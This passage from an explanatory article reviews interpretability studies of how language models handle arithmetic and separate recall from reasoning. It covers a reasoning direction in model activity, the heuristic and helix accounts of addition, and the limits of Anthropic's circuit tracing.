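This doesn't show that the model had memorized the sums. Merullo and colleagues think arithmetic relies on specialized weights whether or not the model has seen a particular problem. An entry for 6 and 9 would be an example, because most text never uses it and its average curvature would be low. Arithmetic also requires an exact answer, so damage small enough to leave an argument intact could easily make a calculation wrong.

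Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a difference in activity instead of weights. They recorded four models' activity at the end of each question, just before the answer, and subtracted the average for questions that call for recall from the average for questions that call for reasoning:

*r* = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

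The result, *r*, is a direction in the model's activity. OpenAI's GPT-4o had rated how much reasoning many of the questions required, and these ratings correlated strongly with how far a model's activity lay along *r* (0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B). Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle. Adding *r* to the activity improved the models' answers to reasoning questions, and subtracting it improved their answers to recall questions.

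The improvement shows that the direction affects what the models do. But the questions were rated by what they seem to require, and a model might answer a reasoning question from memory. If it had memorized the baker's problem, the problem would still be rated as one that needs reasoning. The researchers also tuned the amount of *r* separately for the two kinds of question, so the models weren't choosing the right mode by themselves.

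The two studies also classify arithmetic differently. Hong and colleagues use (5 + 2) × 3 as an example of a reasoning question, while the Goodfire study found that arithmetic gets worse along with factual recall. Both can be right if a model treats a sum as a problem to work out and then uses narrow, stored components to solve it.

Further training might also change the direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that some researchers now use a fixed version of it to guide reinforcement learning. The paper accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question, but asks whether that direction stays the same after training.

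### How far the findings extend

The studies of language models mostly deal with numbers that the model receives as a single token. Llama 3, for instance, has one token for each number up to 999. It can't add such numbers column by column without first recovering their digits, which may be one reason researchers find models using estimates and shortcuts. Models that receive each digit separately, such as Google's Gemma 2, must use at least some different steps.

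Larger models may also use different methods. Nikankin and colleagues found the bag of heuristics in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 as well as in smaller models, which suggests that it isn't just a weakness of small models. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix accounted for less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B than of the two older models, even though Llama got 98% of the sums right and the others about 80%. They suggest that a model may use the helix together with other methods.

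Anthropic's tracing method also has gaps. The features reproduce Claude's internal activity with an error of about 22%, and the method doesn't explain why attention heads copy information from one place and not another. When the researchers changed a feature, the predicted and actual effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. The findings about 36 + 59 are more reliable than an account traced from the features alone, because the researchers checked them by intervening on Claude itself.

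These experiments also make the model answer immediately. A reasoning model can write out a long sum column by column, or run a program if it has the tools. It would then need its internal circuits only for short steps such as 6 + 9 plus a carried 1. Small stored tables would be enough for those steps, and the text the model writes would contain the method for combining the results.
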